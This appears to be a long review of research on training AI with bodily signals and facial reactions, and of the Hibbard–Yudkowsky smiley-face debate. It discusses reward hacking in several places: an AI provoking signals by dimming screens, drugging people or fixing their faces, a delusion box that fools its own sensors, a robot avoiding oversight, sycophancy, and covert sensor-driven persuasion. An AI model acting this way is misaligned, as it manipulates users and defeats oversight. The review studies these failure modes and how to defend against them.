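To evaluate GELI, 300 online workers read conversation excerpts with several possible replies and marked which replies met criteria such as emotional connection. Replies from the GELI model met the connection criterion 39.7% of the time, compared with 30.7% for the original Llama 2. Training on the final ratings alone reduced the figure to 21.3%, and training on faces alone to 22.7%.

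The reward model trained only on ratings gave almost every utterance a similar score, so it gave Llama 2 little guidance. The reward model trained only on faces seems to have encouraged safe, bland replies. When someone described switching to phone appointments with a psychiatrist, the Llama 2 trained with it answered that "it's definitely nice to have more flexibility with healthcare." Readers found 90% of its replies sensible, compared with 80% for the original Llama 2, but seldom felt a connection. People smile at bland remarks out of politeness, and GELI's rule gives a polite smile the same value as a delighted one.

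In the evaluation, the replies people had actually given in the conversations met the connection criterion only 16% of the time, about half as often as the original Llama 2's. Transcribed speech is full of "uh huh" and "yeah", which can be warm and encouraging in person but look poor on a page. Readers were therefore judging how well a reply read, which may differ from how it would feel to receive it. No one rated the tuned model after talking with it, so the experiment doesn't show that the model makes people feel better.

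### Asking a language model to divide the rating

*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) replaces GELI's fixed rule for faces with a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini. Software measured 16 features of the listener's behaviour, including the pitch and loudness of the voice, whether the listener was looking at the screen, nods, head shakes, smiles and the probabilities of eight facial emotions. It averaged each feature over an utterance and described the result in words. The researchers gave o3-mini these descriptions, the transcript and the final rating, and told it to divide the rating among the speaker's utterances so that

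Σ rₜ = R

In one conversation, a speaker asked whether the listener had finished college. A version of the method that used only the transcript scored the question as neutral or slightly positive, while the version that also used descriptions scored it as clearly negative. The researchers suggest that the listener's reaction may have shown discomfort.

Because the utterance scores must add up to the conversation's rating, a remark tends to score lower in a long conversation than an equally good remark in a short one. A rating of 80 gives an average score of 1 across 80 utterances, but 4 across 20.

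The researchers then trained a small reward model to predict the scores from text alone, as in GELI, and used it to fine-tune Llama 2. They chose this old model because newer ones might have been trained on the CANDOR conversations. Online workers again judged the replies. The table shows the percentage of replies that met the connection criterion on CANDOR and on two datasets not used in training. SODA contains dialogues written by an AI, and ESConv contains conversations in which one person gives another emotional support.

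| What the reward model learned from | CANDOR | SODA | ESConv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original Llama 2) | 20.7 | 6.0 | 17.0 |
| Final ratings alone | 2.7 | 1.7 | 19.9 |
| Faces alone | 12.7 | 6.0 | 29.0 |
| Ratings and faces (GELI) | 27.0 | 7.0 | 35.1 |
| Ratings divided by o3-mini, transcript only | 23.7 | 4.7 | 28.1 |
| Ratings divided by o3-mini, transcript and descriptions | 25.0 | 7.7 | 31.9 |

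The last two rows show what the nonverbal cues added. On CANDOR they raised the connection score by 1.3 points, which is well within the variation between different parts of the test set. On SODA they raised it by 3 points, or three more replies in every hundred, and on ESConv by 3.9 points. The score rose on all three datasets, but each method had only one training run. Retraining from a different random start could change a model's score by a few points, and the reported margins of error don't include that uncertainty.

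The older GELI did better on connection than either new version on both CANDOR and ESConv. Letting a language model interpret the cues saved the work of writing a rule but did not improve the results on this criterion. The new method did better on some others. On ESConv, readers said they would talk again to the version with descriptions 39.9% of the time, compared with 31.1% for GELI and 17.1% for the original Llama 2. But they found only 77% of its replies sensible, compared with 92% for the original, so it is doubtful that its warmer replies would be an improvement for someone seeking emotional support.

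The model trained on faces alone scored 8 points below the original model on CANDOR, as in 2024. This may not be independent confirmation, because the 2025 paper probably reused the older reward models. It reports the same training errors for them as the 2024 paper, to the last decimal. On ESConv, training on faces alone helped, perhaps because warm, agreeable replies suit people who want support.

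Scores also can't be compared between the two evaluations, since the original Llama 2 met the connection criterion on 66% of SODA dialogues in 2024 and on 6% in 2025. Workers could mark several replies for each criterion, and they may have become stricter when the set of competing replies changed.

The new method's squared error of 24 looks implausibly low. Always guessing the average rating gave an error of 245, and GELI's summed scores gave 177. If the new method's reward model had predicted the ratings of new conversations this well, the words alone would explain about 90% of the differences in how much people enjoyed talking to each other. The error was more likely calculated from o3-mini's own scores, and o3-mini had been instructed to make those scores add up to the actual rating.

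By another measure, the new reward model seems to have learned little from the faces. It scored utterances only 0.012 higher when the listener had looked positive, compared with 0.063 for GELI. Describing behaviour in words and averaging it over a whole utterance may lose the brief reactions that carry the most information.

### Gaze predicted by another model

People react less visibly when reading a chatbot's answer than in conversation, but their eyes still linger on some words, skip others and go back over sentences. In *Seeing Eye to AI*, Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2025) added information about these eye movements to reward models with a method called GazeReward.

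The researchers used two existing models to predict how a typical person would read each word of an answer, rather than recording anyone's gaze. One model estimated the total time spent looking at the word. The other also estimated the length of the first look, the number of looks, the time before the eyes moved on to later text, and the share of readers who would look at the word. Both had been trained on recordings of people reading ordinary English text. A small network converted the predictions into the same format as the reward model's internal representation of words. The researchers then either placed the converted predictions before the text or added them to the text's representation word by word.

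They tested the method on two collections of answers that people had ranked or rated. The table shows how often each reward model gave the preferred answer a higher score. The figures with gaze are for the best version in each case, so they are somewhat optimistic.

| Base model | OASST1, text only | OASST1, with gaze | HelpSteer2, text only | HelpSteer2, with gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9% | 70.2% | 54.7% | 62.3% |
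| Llama 3 8B | 65.5% | 71.5% | 53.3% | 62.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 66.3% | 71.0% | 54.1% | 58.7% |

Every version with gaze was more accurate than the text-only model, by 1.3 to 9.1 percentage points when averaged over three training runs. The "accuracy gains of over 10%" that the paper lists among its contributions are relative, so a rise from 53.3% to 62.4% counts as 17%. On a third test, RewardBench, the Mistral model's accuracy rose from 41.2% to 60.5%. Guessing would score about 50%, so much of that rise only brought the model up to chance.

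Predicted gaze can't show what a particular reader thought of an answer, because the predictions depend only on the text, which the reward model already has. If one user loves an answer and another hates it, their predicted gaze is identical. GazeReward therefore involves no implicit feedback by the definition used here. The predictions may still help by marking words that people find difficult or important, which a reward model might not learn to identify from only about 6,000 training examples.

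The extra network may also have helped by giving the reward model more parameters. Replacing the gaze predictions with random numbers would test this. *Cognitive Feedback* (Harada and Oseki, 2025) included that check in a similar experiment with EEG, recorded from 12 people as they read sentences from film reviews. A text-only model identified the more positive of two sentences 79.3% of the time. Adding EEG raised this to 82.9%, while adding noise lowered it to 75.4%, so the brain recordings contributed something. The decoded preferences were then used to train GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write more positive reviews, and it did about as well as when trained on human ratings. However, the task was to recognise positive reviews, which readers can do without liking them.

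Lopez-Cardona and colleagues left the tuning of a language model with GazeReward to future work. They also suggested recording people's gaze as they read AI-written answers, which researchers have since done.

### Recorded gaze on AI answers

In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 24 people as they evaluated answers from OASST1, one of the collections used to test GazeReward. People read the answers they preferred differently from those they didn't. For preferred answers, their reading patterns also more closely matched the attention patterns of several language models, meaning how strongly a model draws on each word when it processes the others. This is evidence that gaze contains information about preferences, at least when people know they will have to choose.

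Chang and colleagues went on to tune language models with their recordings of online workers' webcam gaze and mouse movements. Their reward models predicted which of two answers each worker had preferred. The researchers then used these predicted preferences in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on pairs of answers without a separate round of reinforcement learning. DPO uses the same preference formula as an ordinary reward model, but replaces the score of each answer with

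r = β·log(probability under the new model / probability under the original model)

Training therefore makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The constant β controls how far the new model can move from the original.

GPT-4.1-mini, a larger model, scored the answers of eight small language models from 1 to 10 before and after they were trained with direct preference optimization (DPO).

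| Source of the preferences | Accuracy of predicted preferences | Average rise in score |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the answers | 55% | 0.12 |
| Gaze | 61% | 0.11 |
| Mouse movements | 63% | 0.35 |
| Gaze and mouse movements | 64% | 0.19 |
| Workers' own stated choices | – | 0.11 |

Gaze data made the reward model's predictions slightly more accurate, but the language models trained with it were worse. The difference between 0.35 and 0.19 is about twice its standard error, so chance could explain it. The researchers suspect that the reward model had learned from noise in the webcam data, which particularly harmed longer answers. A reward model that predicts preferences better does not necessarily produce a better language model, and most of the evidence on gaze covers only prediction.

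Mouse movements worked better than the workers' own choices, which is surprising because the reward models were trained on those choices. The training method probably explains part of the difference. A reward model's predictions come with a confidence level, and the researchers used a version of DPO that gives confident predictions more influence. The workers' choices had no confidence level, so the researchers used a simpler version for them.

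The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, may also have been unreliable. In a check with 30 questions, it rated the answers 0.47 points better after either text-based training or training with gaze and mouse data. Human raters judged that text-based training made the answers 0.41 points worse and that training with gaze and mouse data made them 0.38 points better. The human ratings favour the behavioural signals, but the raters did not agree closely with one another, and 30 questions are too few to be conclusive.

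Unlike GELI's reward model, this one needs gaze or mouse data for every answer it scores. After each round of training, people would have to read the new model's answers before it could learn from them. Collecting this data is expensive in a laboratory, but a product with millions of users could do it automatically.

### Hearts, skin and pupils

Recent preprints don't appear to include any language model trained on people's heart rate or skin conductance. The gaze experiments of Chang's team and GazeReward used where people look and for how long, and not the size of their pupils. The nearest thing is a proposal by Donoso for "reinforcement learning from human brain", in which people rate a model's answers while a scanner or EEG headset records their brain activity. Training would then maximise the average of

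r + α·B − β·log(probability under the new model / probability under the original model)

Here r is the usual score from a reward model, B is a signal from brain regions that respond to value, and α sets the weight of B. The last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. During training, the language model writes many answers that nobody has read, so a second network would have to predict B, as the driving agents described earlier relied on a predicted pulse.

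Donoso would also record measures such as heart rate and skin conductance, which could show stress, surprise, attention or effort. The proposal includes less direct uses of the signals than as a reward. Signs of confidence could give some ratings more weight, signs of surprise could select answers for closer evaluation, and the reward model could learn to predict the signals along with the ratings. These uses suit heart rate and skin conductance better than the B term does, because both measures mainly reflect arousal. Donoso has not tested the proposal.

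Some systems also put heart and skin data in a language model's prompt, where the data affect what the model writes next but do not change the model itself. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), an experiment on persuasion with hidden sensors, lists systems that use wearable data to discuss a person's health, offer support during stress or recommend changes to sleep. Another system combines skin conductance with mouse behaviour to decide when a language model should help someone who is filling in a survey.

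### A tutor that receives descriptions of the student's face

Facial expressions can be added to a prompt in the same way. *Facial-Expression-Aware Prompting for Empathetic LLM Tutoring* (Feng, Fleig and colleagues, 2026) presents a tutor that receives a short description of the student's face along with the conversation. Software estimates the strength of eight action units in each frame of a video, keeps each unit's highest value, and converts these values into phrases using fixed thresholds. For example, a strength of 1.7 for the muscle that pulls up the corners of the mouth becomes "moderately smiles". The researchers chose the thresholds by discussing them and trying the system on themselves.

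A language model played every student and, at each turn, selected a video of a real person to represent the student's reaction. The people in the videos were imitating expressions from a list of 275, not reacting to a chemistry lesson. The simulated student usually wrote nothing, so the tutor had only the video to judge how the lesson was going.

Five people compared replies from different versions of the tutor in 300 of the conversations. A preference for the reply written with the description counted as +1, a preference for the reply without it as −1, and a tie as 0. On responsiveness to the student's expression, the average was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.35 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Raters also found the replies with descriptions slightly clearer and better as teaching.

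Another version used a picture instead of a description. A frame chosen for its strong expression worked better than a random frame with all three models. GPT-5.1 did better with the description and Claude Opus 4.5 with the picture, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did about equally well with both.

These results mainly show that language models can use a description of a face. The raters could see the student's expression and were asked which reply responded to it, but the text-only tutor had no information about it. That tutor also had to continue a conversation that the face-reading tutor had started. The researchers leave it to studies with real students to test whether the replies help them learn, since a student who is quietly working something out may not welcome a remark about their knitted eyebrows.

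The tutor also learns nothing from one lesson to the next. If its remark about eyebrows annoys a student, it will make the same remark to another student with the same expression. A developer could store each reply with the expression that followed it and train on those pairs, but this would have all the problems of using facial expressions as a reward, including students who smile out of politeness.

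### What companies say about training on expressions

Hume AI, which sells software that recognises and produces emotional expression, has come closest to advertising this kind of training. It released a voice assistant, EVI, in 2024. Biometric Update's *Robots that know if we're sad or happy are coming* reports the company's complaint that other AI systems depend on "superficial human ratings" and its claim that EVI's responses are optimised for users' satisfaction over time. Hume AI's *Emotional intelligence for any application*, an undated product page, advertises that EVI "learns from users' reactions".

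These statements are mainly about the voice, although the company has also sold software that analyses faces. They are also advertising, so we can't tell from them how much users' reactions improved the assistant. Marketplace (2024) reports that Hume trained its AI on podcasts, other media and recordings from its own psychological experiments. Such data can teach a model to recognise or imitate expressions without using anyone's reaction to its replies. Hume AI now describes itself as a "data and evaluation layer" for voice AI, and its products for other developers include systems for collecting human preferences.

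Tangermann, in *Grok's New Face*, describes internal documents, obtained by Business Insider, about a project called "Skippy" at the AI company xAI. To train its chatbot Grok on facial expressions, xAI asked more than 200 employees to let it film them talking to colleagues. Some were uneasy about how it might use their faces. Like the CANDOR recordings, these videos show people reacting to each other. They could help Grok recognise expressions or animate a face of its own, but to learn whether people like Grok's answers, xAI would need to film them reading or hearing those answers.

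## What happens when a system optimises a human reaction

In the experiments described so far, training on human reactions made modest changes to sketches, driving and chatbot replies. A more capable system could find many more ways to raise the same score, and some of them would produce smiles without making anyone happy. Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this problem in 2006. They had in mind machines far more intelligent than people, but much of the argument also applies to ordinary software.

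### Hibbard's proposal

Hibbard (2001), a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, asked in *Super-intelligent Machines* how people could live safely with such machines. He distrusted rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics because rules are ambiguous and a super-intelligent machine could search them for loopholes. He preferred to give machines an emotion, "unconditional love for all humans". Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build what those machines had learned permanently into more intelligent machines, as the source of their reward. The more intelligent machines would also learn to predict future happiness, and engineers could add predictions of health and wealth.

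The column warns against reducing all this to one number, such as average happiness. If three people have happiness levels of 2, 6 and 7 out of 10, the average is 5, but it rises to 6.5 when the unhappiest person dies. Hibbard's model was instead a mother who values each of her children and attends most to the one in need. He later suggested counting a dead person as maximally unhappy, which would lower the average in this example to 4.3.

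### Smiles without happiness

Yudkowsky, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, used the proposal as a cautionary example in a book chapter circulated in 2006. He asked whether a network trained on smiling people would also accept a tiny picture of a smiley face. If it did, a superintelligence rewarded by that network might fill the galaxy with microscopic smileys. The chapter calls this a technical failure. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a critique of such arguments, quotes the definition of a technical failure as code that runs exactly as written but does not do what its programmers think it does.

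Hibbard objected in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) that the scenario contradicts itself because it assumes an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a human face.

Yudkowsky (2006), in the email *Re: Two draft papers*, answered that more intelligence would not correct a faulty reward. Nobody gives the AI its code to check against the programmers' intentions, because the code determines its behaviour. During training the AI cannot make molecule-sized smiley faces, so nobody labels one as a mistake. Once it can, the reward from a vast number of them far outweighs any effect of people's frowns.

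Six days later Yudkowsky added that telling two pictures apart is different from classifying them as people would want. For example, four pixels that can each be black or white make 16 possible images, which can be sorted into smiles and non-smiles in 2¹⁶, or 65,536, ways. If people label ten of the images, 2⁶, or 64, of those ways still fit every label, and which one a network learns depends on how it generalises. Hibbard replied that people agree almost unanimously about what counts as human, and that a sufficiently intelligent system would learn this consensus if it were rewarded for classifying as people do.

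Hibbard was right to expect recognition to improve, and current AI models can easily distinguish a smiley from a smiling person. But this ability helps only if the reward depends on it. If a simpler decoder calculates the reward, a system could correctly predict that its users are unhappy and still get a high score. A decoder that is accurate on ordinary pictures may also misread pictures that a program has searched for. Since 2013 researchers have shown that tiny, carefully chosen changes to an image can fool an otherwise accurate classifier.

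Yudkowsky's strongest version of the objection, in *Magical Categories* (2008), applies even to an AI that classifies every human expression exactly as Hibbard would. While it was weak, such an AI could get smiles only by pleasing people, so it would appear to work. With powerful enough technology, it could fix people's faces in a permanent smile and then make copies of them. Tests on the weak system would not reveal this problem.

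### How Hibbard's position changed

By 2006 Hibbard no longer wanted to fix in advance how an AI recognises happiness. In a 2004 design, one part of the AI keeps learning to recognise people and their happiness, and is rewarded when the people it currently recognises agree with it. Another part learns how to act, and is rewarded for the happiness that the first part recognises.

In an email of 7 June 2006, Hibbard asked Yudkowsky to criticise this version instead, and listed conditions for a fair test. The AI should recognise emotions as well as any human and keep updating that ability. It should give more weight to unhappiness than to happiness, and have no incentive to change the number of people. It should model what makes each person happy in the long term and how people affect one another. Yudkowsky compared these refinements to rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic.

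The 2004 design improves on the original because people can correct the AI's idea of happiness as circumstances change. But it is circular, since the AI's idea of a person determines whose agreement counts. If the AI began to count animated faces as people, those faces could confirm that they were people and that they were happy. In Yudkowsky's version of this objection, the AI mass-produces things that resemble programmers and approve of whatever is easiest to make.

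In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) accepted that his proposal was unsafe because the AI would get more reward by modifying people to be easier to satisfy. He still thought the smiley-face argument was mistaken, but considered it moot.

### Does the argument need a superintelligence?

Without the galaxies and molecular machines, the argument has three premises:

1. The signal has causes besides approval.
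2. The system can affect those causes.
3. Training will lead the system to do so.

Bodily signals can have causes besides approval. Students smiled at a web form that rejected their answers, and a darker screen widens people's pupils even if they are bored.

Which of those causes a system can affect depends on what it controls. A chatbot that produces only text can't dim the screen, but it can joke with users, flatter them or alarm them. An app that chooses colours, sounds and the timing of notifications can widen people's pupils and startle them. A robot can also move too close to people. None of this requires superhuman intelligence. Developers can reduce the risk by letting the system control fewer things.

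The premise about training is less certain, because a system has to try a behaviour, at least by accident, before training can reinforce it. Some shortcuts are easy to find. The simulated car, for example, kept its predicted driver calm by barely moving. But the language models trained on faces alone mostly became bland rather than manipulative.

It is also unclear what goal a more capable system would acquire from a reward for smiles. In the online discussion *Another response is “The AI paralyzes your face into smiling”*, one commenter doubts the system would pursue literal smiles and expects a strange goal only loosely related to them. Another thinks less intelligent systems pick up many separate correlates of the reward, which more intelligent systems combine into broader goals.

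Models can learn to do whatever their grader rewards. Language models trained on people's ratings, for example, tend to become sycophantic, agreeing with users who are wrong. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues taught versions of OpenAI's o3 model that their grader rewarded something different from what their users or developers wanted. Versions from later in training were more likely to do what the grader rewarded. A model trained on a face decoder might likewise learn to get high scores from the decoder even when the user wants something else.

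### How much approval a noisy signal buys

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once people or machines optimise it. The mildest form results from selecting on a noisy measure and requires no manipulation.

Suppose that each of a chatbot's possible answers has some level of approval A, and that a sensor records

S = A + N

where N is noise unrelated to approval. Both are normally distributed with a mean of zero. Approval has a variance of 1 and noise has a variance of 3, so the signal has a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. The correlation between signal and approval is 0.5, which is better than most of the correlations between faces and feelings described earlier.

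Now generate 1,000 answers and choose the one with the highest signal. The largest of 1,000 normally distributed values is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning signal is about 6.5. Only a quarter of the signal's variance comes from approval, so on average only a quarter of that 6.5 is approval:

expected A = S × 1 / (1 + 3) = 6.5 / 4 ≈ 1.6

The other 4.9 is luck. Choosing by approval itself would have gained 3.2, twice as much as choosing by the signal. A developer who watched only the signal would also think the winner was four times as good as it is.

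This result is disappointing but not dangerous, because searching more still helps. Choosing from a million answers raises the expected approval to 2.4. But the search is inefficient, since the developer would need to choose from about 12 billion answers to gain 3.2 by using the signal.

Heavy-tailed noise, in which extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution, can make further searching harmful. Suppose one answer in 500 contains something startling, such as a sudden loud sound, which adds 20 to the signal whatever people think of the answer. A set of 100 answers usually contains no startling ones, and choosing the answer with the highest signal gains about 1.0 on average. A set of 1,000 contains at least one 86% of the time, and a startling answer is then always chosen, so the average gain falls to about 0.45.

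With 10,000 answers there would be about 20 jolts to choose from, and the best of those would be somewhat better than average. But if the noise is truly heavy-tailed, rarer and larger jolts keep appearing as the number of answers grows. The highest signal then depends less and less on approval, and the expected gain shrinks towards zero.

The body limits how strong a reaction can get, since a pupil can't widen much beyond 8 mm and a smile can only get so wide. A decoder's output may have no such limit, especially when the input differs from its training data. A system trained on *predicted* reactions could therefore exploit errors in the predictor without anyone reacting as predicted.

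### Acting on the sensor or the person

In the example with normal noise, selecting answers with a high signal favoured lucky ones but still raised approval, because a high signal was evidence of approval. Approval need not rise if an agent can cause the signal directly. Suppose an agent can divide its effort between writing better answers and dimming the screen. Each unit of effort spent on writing raises both approval and the signal by one unit. Each unit spent on dimming widens the reader's pupils, which raises the signal by three units but doesn't change approval. An agent that maximises the signal will spend all its effort on dimming.

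A high correlation in earlier recordings would not have revealed this problem to the developer, because nobody dimmed the screen during those recordings. Averaging over more people would not help either, since dimming the screen affects all of them.

The agent might also interfere with the sensor. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, describes a thought experiment by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau in which an agent may find a "delusion box" that lets it rewrite its own observations. With the box, it can give itself the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Without the box, it earns r on average. If the agent thinks the box exists with probability P, then using it is worth at least P, and not using it is worth at most rP + (1 − P). The box is certainly the better choice when

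P > 1 / (2 − r)

If honest work earns 0.8, the agent will use the box once it assigns a probability above 83% to the box existing. For a robot rewarded based on facial expressions, the box could be as simple as a photograph of a smiling user held in front of its camera.

Hibbard's remedy is to base the reward on the agent's model of the world rather than on its raw observations. Such a model distinguishes a photograph from a happy person. But this does not stop an agent from producing real smiles by changing the person. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of drugging people so that they approve.

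He therefore also changed who does the judging. The faulty design lets the people of the future rate their own situation. The revised design uses a model of today's people to rate the same future:

| | Future people judge | Today's people judge |
|---|---|---|
| The AI solves people's problems | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The AI drugs everyone into contentment | 1.0 | 0.1 |

With these invented ratings, the original design chooses the drug and the revised one does not. In the revised design, the AI would simulate each person as they are now, let the simulated person explore the future through pictures and sound, and ask for a rating from 0 to 1. This removes the direct reward for altering people's standards. However, the AI also creates the pictures and sound, so it might still gain by making the future look better than it would be. The revised design also learns its reward from explicit feedback from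 people, or at least models of people, rather than from smiles.

### Could bodily signals make AI safer?

Some researchers see human reactions as a protection against harmful AI. Jaques and colleagues expect an AI motivated by visible satisfaction to be safer. They imagine a home assistant that detects anger in a user's voice and learns not to repeat whatever caused it.

This is plausible for harm that people notice and dislike at once. An assistant that learns from a shout should be better than one that ignores it. But reactions don't protect against harm that is hidden or delayed, or that falls on someone off camera. If an assistant deletes a file, the user gets angry only after finding out, so training it to avoid anger also rewards keeping the user unaware. Jaques and colleagues cite a robot tutor that used signs of pleasure and engagement in children's faces as a reward. Such a tutor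 can earn more reward by entertaining the children even when they learn less.

Developers increasingly train language models on feedback from other AI models. Andy Matuschak, who works on tools for thinking and learning, has suggested that a coarse signal of fear or disgust from people might be more trustworthy, particularly if it came from many of them. He suggests that skin conductance measured by a common wearable device might be enough.

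An AI judge may share the blind spots of the model it grades, especially if both learned from similar data. A person's skin conductance is an attractive alternative because it doesn't depend on that data. Using many viewers also helps. In the example with normal noise, averaging the signals of 27 independent viewers raises the gain in approval from 1.6 to 3.1, nearly as much as selecting on approval itself would. But some of the noise usually affects everyone, for example when a soundtrack is loud. If one of the three units of noise variance is common to all viewers, the gain can't exceed 2.3 however many people watch.

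Skin conductance would register delight as well as fear, so a sudden rise across many people would justify checking what the AI did but wouldn't show that it did something wrong. Matuschak notes that researchers could use existing technology to compare such signals with AI feedback. That comparison would need to include cases where the AI judge is known to fail, because human reactions would be most valuable there.

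Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argues that AI should take account of the body's values as well as the brain's. Bodies regulate temperature and blood sugar, fight cancers and protect pregnancies, mostly without people being aware of it. In one of his examples, a woman training for a jiu-jitsu competition tells a robot sparring partner to come at her as hard as it can. The robot has to know how much force her elbow can take, which she couldn't put into words. In another, a teenager with anorexia says that she shouldn't eat, but her heart shows signs of danger.

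These are good reasons for some systems to monitor the body, but they don't show that a bodily signal expresses approval. The force that would break an elbow is a medical fact, and the robot needs a model of joints to use it. A racing heart can mean illness, exercise or excitement, and an agent rewarded for keeping it slow would earn the most if its owner stayed inactive. Miller himself lists cases where the brain should prevail over the body, such as a dying patient who has refused further treatment. The body's needs therefore work better as limits on what a system may do than as a score for it to maximise.

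### Harder to fake, easier to provoke

A sweat response is harder to fake than a rating, which helps when the person giving feedback is unreliable. If a paid rater clicks at random to finish early, their pupils probably won't respond to difficult comparisons. A user who pretends to be angry to get a refund might also show less arousal than one who is actually angry.

Involuntary signals are hard to fake, but this becomes a weakness if the system is the unreliable party. Someone who laughs at a flattering answer can still recognise the flattery and give it a low rating, but she can't stop her pupils from reacting. A reward based on involuntary signals therefore removes her chance to reject a reaction that the system provoked. People can also mislead themselves when they rate, but a system has to persuade them to get a high rating, while it can raise their pulse to 100 just by startling them.

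A person's first reaction may also differ from their judgement after some thought. A health chatbot that correctly advises a user to have a mole examined may frighten her, though she may be grateful a week later. If training penalises her fear, it favours reassurance, and this error will not average out across users because most people find such advice frightening.

Considered judgements can also mislead, because people's explanations can be less reliable than their quick choices. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* describes experiments in which men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. Researchers sometimes secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected, and many happily explained why they had chosen it. This is a reason to collect both kinds of feedback, but it doesn't show that quick reactions are accurate.

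A developer can record people's immediate reactions, ask the same people for ratings days later, and test how the two are related. If a frightened reaction to medical advice usually precedes a good rating, a decoder trained on the later ratings can learn that. The reaction is then early evidence of how people will judge the advice for themselves.

### Comparing safeguards

How well explicit ratings work as a safeguard depends on how they are combined with the signal. Suppose people can also rate each of the 1,000 answers, and their ratings contain noise with a variance of 1 but aren't affected by jolts. The table gives the average approval of the chosen answer under five rules.

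| Rule | Answers that people rate | Normal noise only | With one jolt per 500 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest signal | 0 | 1.6 | 0.45 |
| Random choice among answers with a signal above 4 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Highest rating | 1,000 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Highest weighted average (¾ rating, ¼ signal) | 1,000 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Highest rating among answers with a signal above 4 | About 25 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

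The weighted average is the best rule when the noise is normal, because it weights each measure by its accuracy. With jolts, it does much worse than ratings alone, because a quarter of a jolt still adds five units to an answer's score, enough to rank it above most honest answers.

Using the signal to make a shortlist avoids this. A jolt can put an answer on the list, but the answer is chosen only if people then prefer it to the others. The result is about as good as rating all 1,000 answers, for a fortieth of the work. The protection depends on the raters not being affected by whatever distorted the signal. If the same loud noise startles them and sways their ratings, part of the protection disappears.

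Developers can also limit how strongly training optimises the signal, for example by treating all signals above 4 as equally good. This cap lowers approval somewhat when the noise is normal but more than doubles it when there are jolts, because a jolt no longer scores higher than an ordinary good answer. The agent can still cause the signal directly by dimming the screen until every reading reaches the cap.

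Language-model training usually uses a different limit, a penalty for moving away from the original model. In the simplest case, training with a penalty of strength γ multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(S/γ), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With γ = 2, jolts rise from 0.2% of answers to 98%. Raising γ to 6 keeps them to about 5%, but average approval rises by only 0.17. The penalty alone is therefore a poor defence against rare, extreme signals, and works better with a cap.

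Developers should keep some of people's deliberate judgements out of training and use them to decide when to stop. If the signal keeps rising while those judgements become less favourable, further training is doing harm. The sketch experiment included a check of this kind, a final test in which people said which drawings they preferred.

The most cautious option is to use the signal only as a warning, so that a flinch makes a robot stop and ask. The robot gets no reward for calm faces, so it has no direct incentive to produce them, but it may have an indirect one. If its task reward falls with every second of delay, it can get more reward by working where the person isn't looking, which avoids pauses. Developers can reduce this incentive by not counting pauses against the robot. Repeatedly releasing the version that triggers the fewest warnings also selects for avoiding them. But choosing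 among five versions raises a normally distributed score by only 1.2 standard deviations on average, which is far less selection pressure than choosing among thousands of outputs, and people can examine all five versions first.

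## Influence, consent and law

A chatbot that receives someone's pulse and pupil size in its prompt can use these signals to influence that person, even if it wasn't trained on them. Researchers at Adelaide University in Australia tested whether receiving these signals makes a chatbot more persuasive.

### Arguing with a chatbot that has hidden sensors

For *Sensed but Not Told*, 24 people aged 18 to 40 rated how much they agreed with 20 statements about AI ethics, education, the cost of living and social media. Each person picked four topics on which they held a clear view and argued about each for six to eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. The model took the opposite side and replied in at most two sentences. Participants spoke their answers while wearing a virtual-reality headset with a pulse sensor and eye cameras in its visor. The headset looked and felt the same whether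 or not the model received the sensor data.

The model received the data in two of the four conversations. For each turn, it got the standard deviation of the participant's heart rate and pupil size, along with the resting average of each. The researchers instructed it to infer the person's state, choose a tone and adapt its reply without mentioning the signals. In the other two conversations, it had neither the data nor these instructions. Each participant had one conversation of each kind before the researchers revealed the sensing, and one of each kind afterwards.

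| | Sensing on | Sensing off |
|---|---|---|
| Average persuasiveness rating before disclosure (1–7) | 3.75 | 2.33 |
| Conversations that moved opinion toward the chatbot | 25 of 47 (53%) | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Conversations that moved opinion away from the chatbot | 6 of 47 | 6 of 46 |
| Chatbot replies containing a question mark | 68% | 92% |

The last three rows cover the whole session. The counts of opinion changes exclude three conversations in which the participant began with a neutral rating and so had no side to move from.

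Hidden sensing raised rated persuasiveness by 1.42 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 2.17. The effect on opinions is less certain. Sensing was associated with an extra shift of 0.57 points toward the chatbot's view, but the confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 1.07, so the true effect could be very small. People re-rated each topic straight after the conversation, and nobody checked whether they still held the new opinion a week later.

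Once participants knew about the sensors, they rated the chatbot less persuasive, and the advantage of sensing shrank to 0.33 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Their opinions showed no matching change. Knowing about a persuasive technique may therefore make people think less of it without protecting them much, though the experiment was too small to rule out some protection. One participant who knew about the sensing said they couldn't really tell what the chatbot was doing with it. Disclosure always came halfway through, so tiredness or practice could also have lowered the ratings, but the ratings fell abruptly at that point, which fits disclosure better than tiredness.

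It is also unclear how much the bodily data mattered, because the sensed version of the chatbot had extra instructions. In a preliminary test, four researchers compared replies without knowing which version had produced them. They noticed adaptation to emotion in 99.6% of judgements when the model had both the data and the instruction to use them, 15% when it had only the instruction and 3% when it had only the data. The data clearly changed the replies, but replies that noticeably adapt to emotion are not necessarily more persuasive. Testing a version with the same instructions but another person's heart rate would have shown whether the data had to be accurate.

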